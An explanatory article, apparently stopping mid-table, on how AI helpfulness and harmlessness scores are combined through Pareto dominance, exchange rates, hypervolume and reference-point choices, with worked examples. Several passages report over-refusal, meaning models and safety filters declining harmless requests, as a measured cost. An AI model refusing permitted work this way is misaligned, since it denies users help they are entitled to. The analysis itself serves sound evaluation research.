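# Value judgments in multi-attribute metrics for AI behavior: reference points, normalization, weights and combining formulas

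## What is being scored, and why does it end as one number?

Developers and outside testers judge AI language models on several qualities, called attributes, and score each one separately. Two of the most common are helpfulness, meaning how well a model does what its user asked, and harmlessness, meaning how well it avoids answers that could hurt someone. But a buyer has to pick one model, a leaderboard has to list one first, and a training run needs a single signal to optimize. So someone combines the scores into one number or one ranking. The arithmetic is simple, and much of the thinking behind it comes from economics and engineering. It also requires a value judgment, because someone has to decide how much of a gain in one attribute makes up for a loss in another.

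### From answers to a pair of scores

Developers test a model on a large set of prompts, the questions or instructions that users type. The model answers each one, and a judge scores every answer on each attribute. People judge small samples, but for large ones developers use either a second language model with grading instructions or a reward model, which is trained to score responses on an attribute. Averaging the scores over the prompts gives one number per attribute, and these numbers form a vector, in the simplest case a pair.

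*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, in this way on about 8,200 prompts. One reward model scored helpfulness. A second model produced a "cost" that rises with harm, and Li and colleagues flipped its sign to get a harmlessness score, so that higher is better on both attributes. The scores have no natural unit, and those for harmlessness ranged from −11.77 to 13.05. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used an automatic grader that scored each answer 0 or 1 for safety and scored the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

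Some valuation has already happened by this stage. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean-English benchmark of security risks, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) count a harmful detail once, twice or three times, depending on a severity tier set by Korean policy experts. The score may also describe more than a model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that the score of an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools, belongs to the whole configuration of model, tools, prompts and budget. Some of the requests that Claude Fable 5's safety filters flag go to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

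### Why the two attributes conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most directly in refusals. A model that declines nearly every request gives almost no harmful answers but is almost useless. Li and colleagues trained one version of their model on harmlessness alone. It refused most prompts, scoring 13.05 on harmlessness and −7.21 on helpfulness. The version trained on helpfulness alone scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness.

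Milder interventions show the same trade-off. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), adding a written safety instruction to a model cut the share of harmful attacks that succeeded from 26.5% to 13.8%. It also raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model turned down, from 11.6% to 19.6%. An automated search for a better instruction lowered the attack success rate further, but every version it found during training that did so also raised over-refusal at least slightly.

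Better training can improve one attribute without worsening another, though the two conflict again once the easy improvements have been made. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The first had learned to comply or refuse, while the second had learned to give as much help as the safety policy allows, such as general information without the dangerous specifics. Human reviewers rated the second about as safe as the first (0.90 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). They found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%.

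### What dominance can rank

The rest of the argument uses a made-up example of five models, each scored from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. Model A scores (90, 60) and answers freely. Model C scores (50, 90) and refuses many requests. Model B, at (68, 72), is between them. Models D and E are weak.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | none |
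| B | 68 | 72 | none |
| C | 50 | 90 | none |
| D | 10 | 55 | A, B, C |
| E | 45 | 5 | A, B, C |

Model X dominates model Y if X is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of compared models or settings that none of the others dominates, here A, B and C. Both definitions are standard, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives them for systems that learn from several reward signals at once.

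Ranking by dominance requires people to agree only that these are the attributes that matter and that more of each is better. Nobody who accepts both can prefer D to A. But dominance doesn't rank A, B and C against one another, so all six orderings of those three models are consistent with it. The result is a partial order. Hayes and colleagues point out that picking the best option then requires additional information about how to prioritise the attributes.

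Real comparisons leave similar gaps. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. Harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. The results for five of the models follow; lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
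| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Five models make ten pairs. Dominance settles five of them: Qwen and Falcon each beat Llama on both counts, and all three beat Airavata. It leaves the other five open, including every pair with DeepSeek in it. (Airavata also shows that frequent refusal is no guarantee of safety. Across all 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated.)

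### Exchange rates and combining formulas

Whether DeepSeek ranks above Airavata depends on how bad harmful compliance is relative to over-refusal. DeepSeek is 40.44 points better on over-refusal and 18.01 points worse on harmful compliance, so the two tie if one point of harmful compliance is as bad as about 2.25 points of over-refusal. Someone who thinks the two failures are equally bad, point for point, would rank DeepSeek higher, while someone who thinks harmful compliance is three times as bad would rank Airavata higher.

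That figure is an exchange rate: how many points of one attribute count, under a given metric, as worth one point of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a platform for ranking language models, brings the idea over from consumer theory. Draw a curve through all the score pairs that a person finds equally good. The steepness of the curve at any point is the rate at which that person would swap one attribute for the other there. If a formula *f* turns helpfulness *h* and harmlessness *s* into one number, its exchange rate at a given point is

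(∂*f*/∂*s*) ÷ (∂*f*/∂*h*),

the points of helpfulness that one extra point of harmlessness is worth. The rate can be the same everywhere or vary with the scores. Moving from A to C in the made-up example gives up 40 points of helpfulness for 30 of harmlessness, so at a constant rate C comes out ahead only if a point of harmlessness is worth more than 1.33 points of helpfulness.

A combining formula, or scalarization, is a rule that turns several attribute scores into one number, the composite score. Any two numbers are either equal or in order, so the formula settles every comparison that dominance leaves open. To do this, it must contain an exchange rate between attributes, even if its author never considered one. For example, the "balanced" safety score in *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging models, is the plain average of the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless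 prompts not refused. Answering one more harmful prompt per hundred is therefore offset by refusing one fewer harmless prompt per hundred. In the results of Li and colleagues, the model that refuses most prompts has a higher average score (2.92) than the one trained only to help (−1.12). Anyone who values a point of harmlessness at less than about two thirds of a point of helpfulness would reverse that order.

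A single number makes methods easier to compare. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports refusal rates on benign and on harmful requests, but notes that the two move in opposite directions and do not allow a direct comparison between methods. It then uses F1, a standard formula for combining two kinds of error into one score. The pressure to use one number is stronger in training, because most learning algorithms maximise a single reward. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score. Formulas also change over time. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the benchmark suite HELM first ranked models by how often each beat the others, and its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to average scores.

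### Why measurement cannot supply the rate

An exchange rate between help and harm is a normative judgment about what ought to count and how much. Testing can establish that one model refuses 9 more harmless requests in a hundred than another, or that it gives 18 fewer dangerous answers. With enough work, testing might also trace the effects of those refusals and answers in the world. But two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much harm is acceptable for a given amount of help.

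Developers sometimes make such decisions openly. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote that the cybersecurity filters on the public version were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The company had "opted for a wider safety margin" because of the new model's greater cyber capabilities. For Opus 5, Anthropic had stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code so that its coding customers could write more secure software. Tests can measure how often each filter stops a harmless request, but not how many interrupted programmers one prevented break-in is worth. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly makes the choice between its stricter and milder settings depend on the deployer's goal.

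Yuan and colleagues measured something like people's values when they asked human reviewers to pick the answer that struck the right balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The result shows what those reviewers prefer, but adopting their preferences as the right rate is a further step that decides whose judgment counts. Hayes and colleagues note that market prices can serve as the rates where every objective is a quantity of goods for sale on an open market, but harmful answers have no market price.

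Letting each user pick a personal rate does not help much either, because a harmful answer often hurts someone who had no part in the conversation. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues that leaderboard users have different needs, so one may prefer a large model with 95% accuracy and another a smaller one with 90%. Personal rates work well for accuracy and size, because whoever picks the smaller model also lives with its mistakes. Hayes and colleagues object on similar grounds to leaving the choice to engineers, who end up guessing the preferences of the people entitled to decide when they design a reward. For a water reservoir, those people might be the government.

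The judgment is sometimes easy. With a constant exchange rate, Qwen beats both DeepSeek and Falcon in the table above as long as one point of harmful compliance is worth between about 0.02 and 54 points of over-refusal. That range is wide enough that it probably includes most people's values. But Falcon wins at rates above 54, which are not absurd if the harmful answer is a usable recipe for a weapon.

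### Rating one model and rating a set

So far each model has been a single point, but some methods produce a set of trade-offs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduced MAESTRO, which trains one model to follow a preference stated at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and geese if all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it declines to answer. Lee, Cho and Park ran the model at eleven settings and plotted the score pairs as a front.

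A, B and C could be three rival products, or three settings of one such steerable model. The scores are the same in either case, but the metric has a different purpose. With rival products, someone has to choose one, and the metric should identify the best. With a steerable method, the choice comes later, perhaps from each user, and the metric should measure how good a range of options the method offers. Hayes and colleagues make the corresponding distinction between algorithms that learn a single policy, which suit cases where the user's priorities are known and stable, and algorithms that learn many, which suit cases where those priorities are unknown or likely to change.

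Even when the choice is postponed, comparing methods still involves the trade-off. Li and colleagues compared the fronts of three steerable approaches. Their own method and one that trains a separate model for each setting both beat the third, which blends the parameters of two single-attribute models, along the whole front. Their method did better in most cases at the balanced settings, while training separate models did slightly better at the lopsided ones. Neither of these two fronts dominates the other, so ranking them requires deciding how much each region of the front matters. The usual tool is hypervolume, the area or volume of score space that a set of models dominates, measured from a reference point.

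A trade-off can enter a metric at four places:

- the reference point, the vector of poor scores from which hypervolume is measured;
- the common scale, onto which normalization brings attribute scores before anyone combines them;
- the weights, which multiply the attributes' scores;
- the combining formula itself, which may add the scores, multiply them or keep only the worst.

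## How does hypervolume measure a set of trade-offs?

Hypervolume comes from research on evolutionary algorithms, search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it through selection and random variation. By the late 1990s, several of these algorithms could return a whole front of trade-offs in one run, but most comparisons between them were qualitative. Zitzler and Thiele introduced hypervolume as a quantitative way to compare them in *Multiobjective optimization using evolutionary algorithms* (1998). In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (1999), they used it to compare five algorithms on a packing problem with two to four competing profit totals. They called it the "size of the space covered" and measured it from the origin.

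### Calculating the area

For each model in a set, draw a box with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the model's scores. The box contains every combination of scores, from the reference point up, that the model matches or beats. Hypervolume is the volume of all the boxes together, with overlaps counted once:

HV(*S*; *r*) = volume of the union, over all models *x* in *S*, of [*r*₁, *x*₁] × … × [*r*ₘ, *x*ₘ]

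Here *S* is the set of models, *r* is the reference point and *m* is the number of attributes. With two attributes, the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area.

The made-up models A, B and C score (90, 60), (68, 72) and (50, 90), with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's rectangle has an area of 90 × 60 = 5,400 and C's has an area of 50 × 90 = 4,500. They overlap in a rectangle of 50 × 60 = 3,000, so together they cover 6,900. Nearly all of B's rectangle (68 × 72 = 4,896) lies inside the other two. The part outside them runs from 50 to 68 on helpfulness and from 60 to 72 on harmlessness, which adds 18 × 12 = 216. The total is 7,116 out of a possible 10,000. Models D and E add nothing, because A's rectangle contains both of theirs.

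A quicker method is to sort the models by helpfulness, cut the region into vertical strips and add their areas: 50 × 90 + 18 × 72 + 22 × 60 = 7,116. This works for any number of models on two attributes. Exact calculation becomes slow with more attributes. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (Golovin and Zhang, 2020) gives the best known running time for *n* points and *k* attributes as about *n* to the power *k*/2. With ten attributes, doubling the number of models would multiply the running time by about 32.

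For a single model, hypervolume is the product of its distances from the reference point, (*h* − *r*₁)(*s* − *r*₂), known in bargaining theory as the Nash product. On their own, A scores 5,400, B 4,896 and C 4,500.

### What a model adds to a set

B alone has a hypervolume of 4,896, but it adds only 216 to a set that already contains A and C. Removing A from the set of three would reduce the hypervolume by 1,320, and removing C would reduce it by 900. Adding a second model with the same scores as A would not change it.

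This dependence on the other points in the set matters when hypervolume is used as a training signal. Guevara, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, trained generators of molecules and peptides to produce samples with a large joint hypervolume. They showed that no fixed score per sample can replace this goal, since each sample's value depends on what the others already cover. Their method instead scores each sample by the volume it adds to a batch from the current generator, and recalculates that score as the generator changes.

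The exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness for one model also depends on the other models in the set. Raising B's helpfulness by one point adds a strip 12 points high, while raising its harmlessness by one point adds a strip 18 points wide, so a point of harmlessness is worth 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5 points of helpfulness for B. The same calculation gives very different rates for A and C.

| Model | Area from one more point of helpfulness | Area from one more point of harmlessness | Helpfulness points that one harmlessness point is worth |
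|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 22 | 0.37 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 1.50 |
| C | 18 | 50 | 2.78 |

These rates follow from the positions of the neighboring models and, for A and C, also from the reference point, and nobody chose them. A developer who wants to raise the set's hypervolume gains almost three times as much from making A, the least harmless of the three models, even more helpful as from making it less harmful. This incentive may be sensible if C is available to anyone who needs a cautious model, but it is harder to defend if many people will use A regardless.

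### Why researchers like it

Hypervolume's main advantage is that it always gives the better of two sets the higher value. Set A is better than set B if, for every model in B, A has a model that matches or beats it, and A also has at least one model that nothing in B matches or beats. A measure with this property is strictly dominance-compliant (Pareto-compliant in the literature). Hypervolume has the property because the better set covers all the area the other set covers and some additional area.

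Simpler measures can fail this test. Counting the undominated models in a set, for example, gives A, B and C a score of 3, but gives a single new model at (95, 95), which dominates all of them, a score of 1. Hypervolume rises from 7,116 to 9,025. Guerreiro and Fonseca (2016), in *Hypervolume Sharpe-Ratio Indicator*, cite counting as a measure that can favor solutions off the Pareto front over solutions that dominate them. Other measures are only weakly compliant, meaning that they never give the better set a lower value but may give it the same one.

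According to *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026), hypervolume is the only commonly used measure of a single set known to be strictly compliant. Newer alternatives include a strictly compliant version of R2 for two attributes, presented in *R2 v2* (2024). R2 is an older measure that averages the best results under many different weightings.

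The guarantee, as Guerreiro and Fonseca state it, covers only points that beat the reference point on every attribute. A model at (100, 0) would be the most helpful in the example and nothing would dominate it, but its rectangle has no height, so adding it leaves the total at 7,116. *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (2026) describes another strictly compliant measure, which adds lower-dimensional terms such as lengths to the volume, so points like this one still add to the score.

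### What dominance does not settle

Compliance constrains how a measure ranks two sets only when one set is better than the other in the dominance sense. Suppose one steerable method offers A and B, and another offers B and C. Neither set is better in that sense, because nothing in the second matches A and nothing in the first matches C. Hypervolume still ranks the first set higher, with 6,216 for A and B against 5,796 for B and C.

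Any measure that ranks all sets has to decide such cases, so it must favor some kinds of set for reasons other than dominance. Plain area is one way to decide them. Emmerich (2026), in *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement*, considers weighted versions, in which some regions of score space count for more than others. Provided the total is finite, a weighted version is strictly compliant exactly when the weight is positive almost everywhere. If area above a harmlessness of 60 counts double, for example, the measure is still strictly compliant, but B and C now score higher, by 7,512 to 7,032. Compliance is therefore not a reason to prefer plain hypervolume to this weighted version.

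In 1999, Zitzler and Thiele warned that their hypervolume measure may give more weight to convex regions of a front, which bulge outward, than to concave ones, and so overrate certain solutions. They therefore also reported the share of one algorithm's solutions that another's matched or beat. This second measure relies on dominance alone, but it doesn't show how much better one algorithm's solutions are than the other's.

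The example shows why hypervolume favors fronts that bulge outward. B, at (68, 72), lies slightly inside the straight line from C to A, which passes through (68, 76.5). B adds an area of 216. It would have added 297 on the line, and 378 at (68, 81), which is as far outside the line as B is now inside it. Balanced models therefore add the most area where the front bulges. A person who would only ever use an extreme model, such as A or C, has no reason to care about this extra area.

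### Hypervolume as the chance of meeting a random standard

Hypervolume can also be read as a probability, which makes its assumptions easier to judge. Suppose a user has minimum standards for helpfulness and harmlessness, each drawn independently and uniformly at random from 0 to 100. The user is satisfied if at least one model in the set meets both standards. The pairs of standards that some model meets make up the region that the set covers, so the chance of satisfying the user is 7,116 ÷ 10,000, or 71.16%.

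Guerreiro and Fonseca use this interpretation for single solutions, with a decision maker's goals distributed uniformly over a box. In *A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making* (2015), Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva extend it to sets of solutions and to other distributions. They ask people which scores they would certainly reject and which would fully satisfy them, then derive a probability of acceptance for the scores in between. Plain hypervolume corresponds to a probability that rises linearly with the score, so 50% of the imagined users would accept a harmlessness of 50 and 60% would accept a harmlessness of 60.

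The user also gets no value from a model that misses either standard by a single point, and no extra value from one that exceeds both by a wide margin.

How much B adds depends on whether users' standards for the two attributes are independent. If the standards for each attribute are still spread uniformly, but each user has the same standard for both, B satisfies the 68% of users whose standard is 68 or lower. A and C satisfy no one else, and without B the set would satisfy only 60%. If users who are stricter about one attribute are instead more lenient about the other, so that their two standards always add up to 100, the set satisfies 80% of users with or without B.

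| How the two standards are related | Users satisfied by A, B and C | Share that only B satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 68% | 8% |
| Independent (hypervolume) | 71.16% | 2.16% |
| Always add up to 100 | 80% | 0% |

Finding out which row is closest to the truth requires data about users. Someone who reports hypervolume has in effect chosen the middle row, usually without such data.

The calculation also assumes that users find the model that suits them. With a steerable model they may not, because a setting labeled "80% harmless" may not produce the trade-off the user had in mind. Swapping the labels on A and C would not change the hypervolume. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated humanoid robots with adjustable walking styles. In one of its two main simulation setups, combining the rewards at the earliest stage of training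 gave a hypervolume of 0.316, against 0.103 to 0.109 for three other approaches. But it also gave the least precise control. Changing one style setting moved the intended behavior only 1.61 times as much as it disturbed the others, compared with at least 2.04 times for the alternatives.

### Hypervolume as an average over directions

Golovin and Zhang proved that hypervolume is also an average over many different scoring formulas. In their result, each formula corresponds to a direction from the reference point into score space. For two attributes, with the reference point at (0, 0), it becomes

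HV(*S*) = (π/4) × average over θ of [ max over models in *S* of ( min( *h* ÷ cos θ, *s* ÷ sin θ ) )² ]

where the angle θ is uniform between 0° and 90°. Each angle can stand for a person who wants helpfulness and harmlessness in a particular ratio. At 45° the person wants equal amounts, and nearer 90° almost only harmlessness. The inner minimum measures how far a model gets along that direction before one of its attributes runs out. The person then picks the model that gets furthest, and the formula squares that distance and averages over everyone.

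For a person at 45°, the three models reach 85 (A), 96 (B) and 71 (C), so B is best. A is best at 30° and C at 60°. Over the whole range, A is best for 46% of directions, B for 15% and C for 39%.

The general version, for *k* attributes and a reference point *z*, is

HV(*S*) = *c*ₖ × average over λ of [ max over *y* in *S* of minᵢ ( max(0, (*y*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ) ÷ λᵢ) )ᵏ ], with *c*ₖ = π^(*k*/2) ÷ (2ᵏ Γ(*k*/2 + 1))

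Here λ is a random direction drawn uniformly from the part of the unit sphere where every component is at least zero, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Averaging the formula over a sample of directions also gives an estimate of the hypervolume, which avoids the heavy computation of an exact calculation.

Uniform angles imply a particular mix of preferences. About 41% of the imagined people want a ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness between 1:2 and 2:1. About 20% want more than three times as much harmlessness as helpfulness, and another 20% or so want the opposite. None of them lets a surplus of one attribute make up for a shortage of the other. Squaring adds another value judgment, because equal improvements count for more when they go to people whom the set already serves well. For example, extending someone's reach from 100 to 110 adds 2,100 to the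 quantity being averaged, but extending it from 50 to 60 adds only 1,100. With *k* attributes the square becomes a *k*th power, so this effect gets stronger as *k* increases.

A different spread of tastes, combined with a correspondingly different way of measuring reach, can also produce the same rankings. Doubling every harmlessness score doubles every hypervolume measured from (0, 0), so all rankings stay the same. But the person at 45° on the new scale wants twice as much helpfulness as harmlessness on the old one. The random-standards interpretation is less sensitive to rescaling, because standards that are uniform over a box remain uniform when the box is stretched.

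Hypervolume doesn't require the user to specify a distribution of preferences, which Guevara and colleagues count as an advantage. But Golovin and Zhang's formula shows that it gives the same result as averaging over a particular distribution, which the user never sees.

Expected utility is a related measure with an explicit distribution of weights. As defined in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is the average score people get when their weights are drawn at random and each person chooses the model with the highest weighted sum. Huang and colleagues, who reported it alongside hypervolume, drew 50 sets of weights from a named distribution that favors lopsided weights. A model can add to hypervolume without adding to expected utility. In the example, expected utility with uniformly drawn weights is 81.4 both with and without B, because either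 A or C beats B under every weighting. Under hypervolume's worst-attribute scoring, B is the best choice for about one person in seven.

### Where the best points fall on a front

Researchers long disagreed about where to place a fixed number of settings on a known front to get the largest hypervolume. Auger, Bader and colleagues collected the conflicting beliefs in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* (2011). Some researchers thought that hypervolume favored convex regions, others that it favored the ends of the front, and others that it produced well-spread points.

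The same group had worked out the answer for two attributes in *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (2009). Moving one setting along the front, with its neighbors fixed, changes only the rectangle that this setting alone covers. In the notation used here, with settings sorted by helpfulness, the rectangle has the area (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁)(*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁). It is largest where

steepness of the front at setting *i* = (*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁) ÷ (*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁)

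On a straight front the steepness is the same everywhere, and the condition then requires equal gaps between neighbors. The best settings are therefore evenly spaced. (Whether they include the two ends of the front depends on the reference point.)

Curved fronts have no such simple solution, so Auger and colleagues asked what happens as the number of settings grows. They found that the density of settings, measured along the horizontal axis, approaches a limit proportional to the square root of the negative of the front's slope:

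density at *h* ∝ √(−*g*′(*h*)), where *s* = *g*(*h*) describes the front

They acknowledge that part of the derivation is heuristic, but numerical searches support it. On one standard test problem, the best arrangements they found for 10, 100 and 1,000 points quickly approached the formula's prediction as the number of points increased.

Because of the square root, hypervolume spaces settings in a way that falls between even spacing by helpfulness, which has a constant density along the helpfulness axis, and even spacing by harmlessness, which has a density proportional to the slope. On a front where harmlessness equals 100 − *h*²/100, for example, the first gains in helpfulness reduce harmlessness only slightly and later ones reduce it more. In the most cautious quarter of the helpfulness range, from 0 to 25, harmlessness stays above 93. Even spacing by helpfulness would put 25% of the settings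 there, and even spacing by harmlessness about 6%. The spacing that maximizes hypervolume puts 12.5% there, which leaves few options for someone who cares mostly about eliminating the last few dangerous answers.

The density depends only on the front's slope, not on whether the front bends outward or inward. Auger and colleagues present this as a correction to the 1999 warning about convex regions, but the two claims concern different things. A model between fixed neighbors adds more area if the front bulges there, as B's case showed. The 2009 result is about how the best settings are distributed along a front whose shape is already fixed.

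The settings that maximize hypervolume are packed most densely along the front where it slopes at 45°, meaning that a gain of one point in helpfulness comes with a loss of one point in harmlessness. Where the rate is ten to one in either direction, there are fewer than half as many settings per unit of length along the front. Auger and colleagues connect the dense stretches with "knee points," which decision makers are thought to find interesting. But the location of the 45° point depends on how the axes are scaled. Stretching the harmlessness axis to ten times its length moves that point to another part of the front without changing which settings maximize hypervolume.

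## What changes when the reference point moves?

The hypervolumes of the made-up models so far all use (0, 0) as the reference point, but the definition doesn't specify one, so whoever calculates a hypervolume has to choose it. Moving the reference point changes how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, and it can change which model or method ranks first.

### The exchange rate for one model

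Call the reference point (*r*ₕ, *r*ₛ). A single model's hypervolume is then (*h* − *r*ₕ)(*s* − *r*ₛ). One more point of harmlessness adds *h* − *r*ₕ to this product, and one more point of helpfulness adds *s* − *r*ₛ. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two:

points of helpfulness that one point of harmlessness is worth = (*h* − *r*ₕ) ÷ (*s* − *r*ₛ)

For model A, at (90, 60), the rate is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5 when the reference point is (0, 0) and 90 ÷ 10 = 9 when it is (0, 50). The rate rises because A is only 10 points above the new reference point on harmlessness. One more point of harmlessness increases that distance by a tenth, whereas A needs nine more points of helpfulness to increase its helpfulness distance of 90 by a tenth. In general, a model's hypervolume responds most to the attribute on which the model is closest to the reference point.

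Each of the three undominated models can win:

| Reference point | A (90, 60) | B (68, 72) | C (50, 90) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 90 × 60 = 5,400 | 68 × 72 = 4,896 | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | A |
| (0, 50) | 90 × 10 = 900 | 68 × 22 = 1,496 | 50 × 40 = 2,000 | C |
| (40, 50) | 50 × 10 = 500 | 28 × 22 = 616 | 10 × 40 = 400 | B |

If the helpfulness coordinate stays at 0, A wins as long as the harmlessness coordinate is below 22.5, and C wins above that.

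Choosing a very distant reference point also involves a value judgment. From (−1000, −1000), the exchange rate is close to 1 for all three models, so the ranking is nearly the same as adding the two scores, and A wins. From (−2000, −1000), the rate is close to 2 and C wins. At these distances, the rate depends almost entirely on the direction in which someone moved the reference point, rather than on the models' scores.

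### Comparing sets

When hypervolume measures a set of models, the reference point affects how much the models at the ends contribute. The set of A and B has a larger hypervolume than the set of B and C when the reference point is (0, 0), at 6,216 to 5,796, but a smaller one when it is (0, 50), at 1,716 to 2,396. Lowering the reference point's harmlessness coordinate by 1 adds an area equal to the helpfulness of the set's most helpful model, which is 90 for A and B and 68 for B and C. Lowering it from 50 to 0 therefore adds 4,500 to the first set and 3,400 to the second. In general, a lower harmlessness coordinate favors the set whose most helpful model has the higher helpfulness score.

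In an example from *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017), where lower scores are better, moving the reference point reverses which of two sets has the larger hypervolume. From the reference point (11, 9), the first set has a hypervolume of 44 and the second 40. From (10, 11), the first has 48 and the second 49. Such reversals can happen only when neither set is better in the dominance sense.

Li and Yao propose a measure that needs no reference point. They calculate the smallest total distance that the members of one set would have to move for the set to match or beat every member of the other. The set of A and B would need to move 18 points, by raising B's harmlessness from 72 to 90. The set of B and C would need to move 22, by raising B's helpfulness from 68 to 90, so A and B rank higher. But adding up distances still sets an exchange rate between the attributes, because it treats a point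 of helpfulness as equal to a point of harmlessness. If harmlessness were reported on a scale from 0 to 200 instead, the distances would be 36 and 22, and B and C would rank higher.

### Rules in recent papers

Three 2026 papers on training models for several attributes use three different rules.

Lee and colleagues, whose MAESTRO method trains one steerable language model, set the reference point by taking the worst score on each attribute across all the methods and settings they compare, then subtracting 10% of the range of scores on that attribute "for numerical stability." Measured from this point, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of attributes in their main results. For harmlessness and helpfulness on one set of prompts, it scored 10.59, against 9.48 for the next best method, which blends separately trained models. For summary quality and faithfulness to the original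 text, it scored 1.478 against 1.470. These last two scores are averages over five runs, and MAESTRO's results varied with a standard deviation of 0.111, so a modest change in the reference point could plausibly reverse their order.

*APEX* (2026) studies image generators scored on four attributes: text accuracy, predicted human preference, technical quality and aesthetic appeal. To compare finished models, it uses the scores of the base model, before this training, as the reference point, with the stated aim of making the gains from training intuitive to compare. To track progress during training, it uses a set of lower scores from early in training. Measured from the base model's scores, the model trained with the new method, also called APEX, has 10.9 times the hypervolume of one trained with fixed equal weights.

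The published scores are enough to repeat the calculation from other points. The following table gives each model's hypervolume relative to the fixed-weight model's:

| Reference point | APEX | Trained only on predicted preference | Fixed equal weights | Trained only on text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's scores | 10.9 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Early-training scores | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
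| Zero on every attribute | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.96 |

APEX leads in every row, but its advantage shrinks from more than tenfold to 8%. Much of the larger figure comes from the aesthetic score. APEX raised it by 0.53 points from the base model's 5.39, and fixed weights raised it by 0.12, so APEX's gain is 4.4 times as large. Measured from zero, the two scores are 5.92 and 5.51, a 7% difference. *APEX* describes the tenfold lead as quantifying "Pareto dominance," but APEX doesn't dominate the fixed-weight model, because its text accuracy is lower (0.83 against 0.88).

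The order of the other models also changes. The model trained only on predicted preference falls from second place to last when the reference point moves from the base model's scores to zero. The model trained only on text accuracy has a hypervolume of zero when measured from the base model's scores, although its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Its technical quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, and either decline alone would have made its hypervolume zero.

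*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) adapts a chatbot's answers to individual users from only 20 examples each. It uses min–max scaling to turn the lowest score on each attribute into 0 and the highest into 1, then takes the origin as the reference point. If the lowest and highest scores come from the compared models, a model that scores lowest on one attribute gets a hypervolume of zero, even if it scores highest on another. For example, if models A, B and C have scaled helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0.45, 0.4) and (0, 1), B has a hypervolume of 0.18, while A, the most helpful, and C, the most harmless, both have zero.

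A steerable method that offered A and C as its two settings would also score zero. A mediocre model at (51, 61) would beat it, since that model is one point above the lowest score on each attribute. The scaling multiplies every hypervolume by the same number, so the rankings are the same as those measured on the original scale from (50, 60), the nadir point, which combines the worst score on each attribute along the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues compare whole fronts, so a method in their study can still gain area from its intermediate points, but the points with the lowest score on some attribute would add nothing.

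### When competitors move the reference point

A rule that sets the reference point from the worst scores in a comparison makes the result depend on which models are included. Suppose someone ranks A, B and C one by one with the 10% rule. Helpfulness ranges from 50 to 90 and harmlessness from 60 to 90, so the reference point is (50 − 4, 60 − 3) = (46, 57), and B wins. Then they add one of the two dominated models, D at (10, 55) or E at (45, 5).

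| Models compared | Reference point | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (46, 57) | 44 × 3 = 132 | 22 × 15 = 330 | 4 × 33 = 132 | B |
| A, B, C, D | (2, 51.5) | 88 × 8.5 = 748 | 66 × 20.5 = 1,353 | 48 × 38.5 = 1,848 | C |
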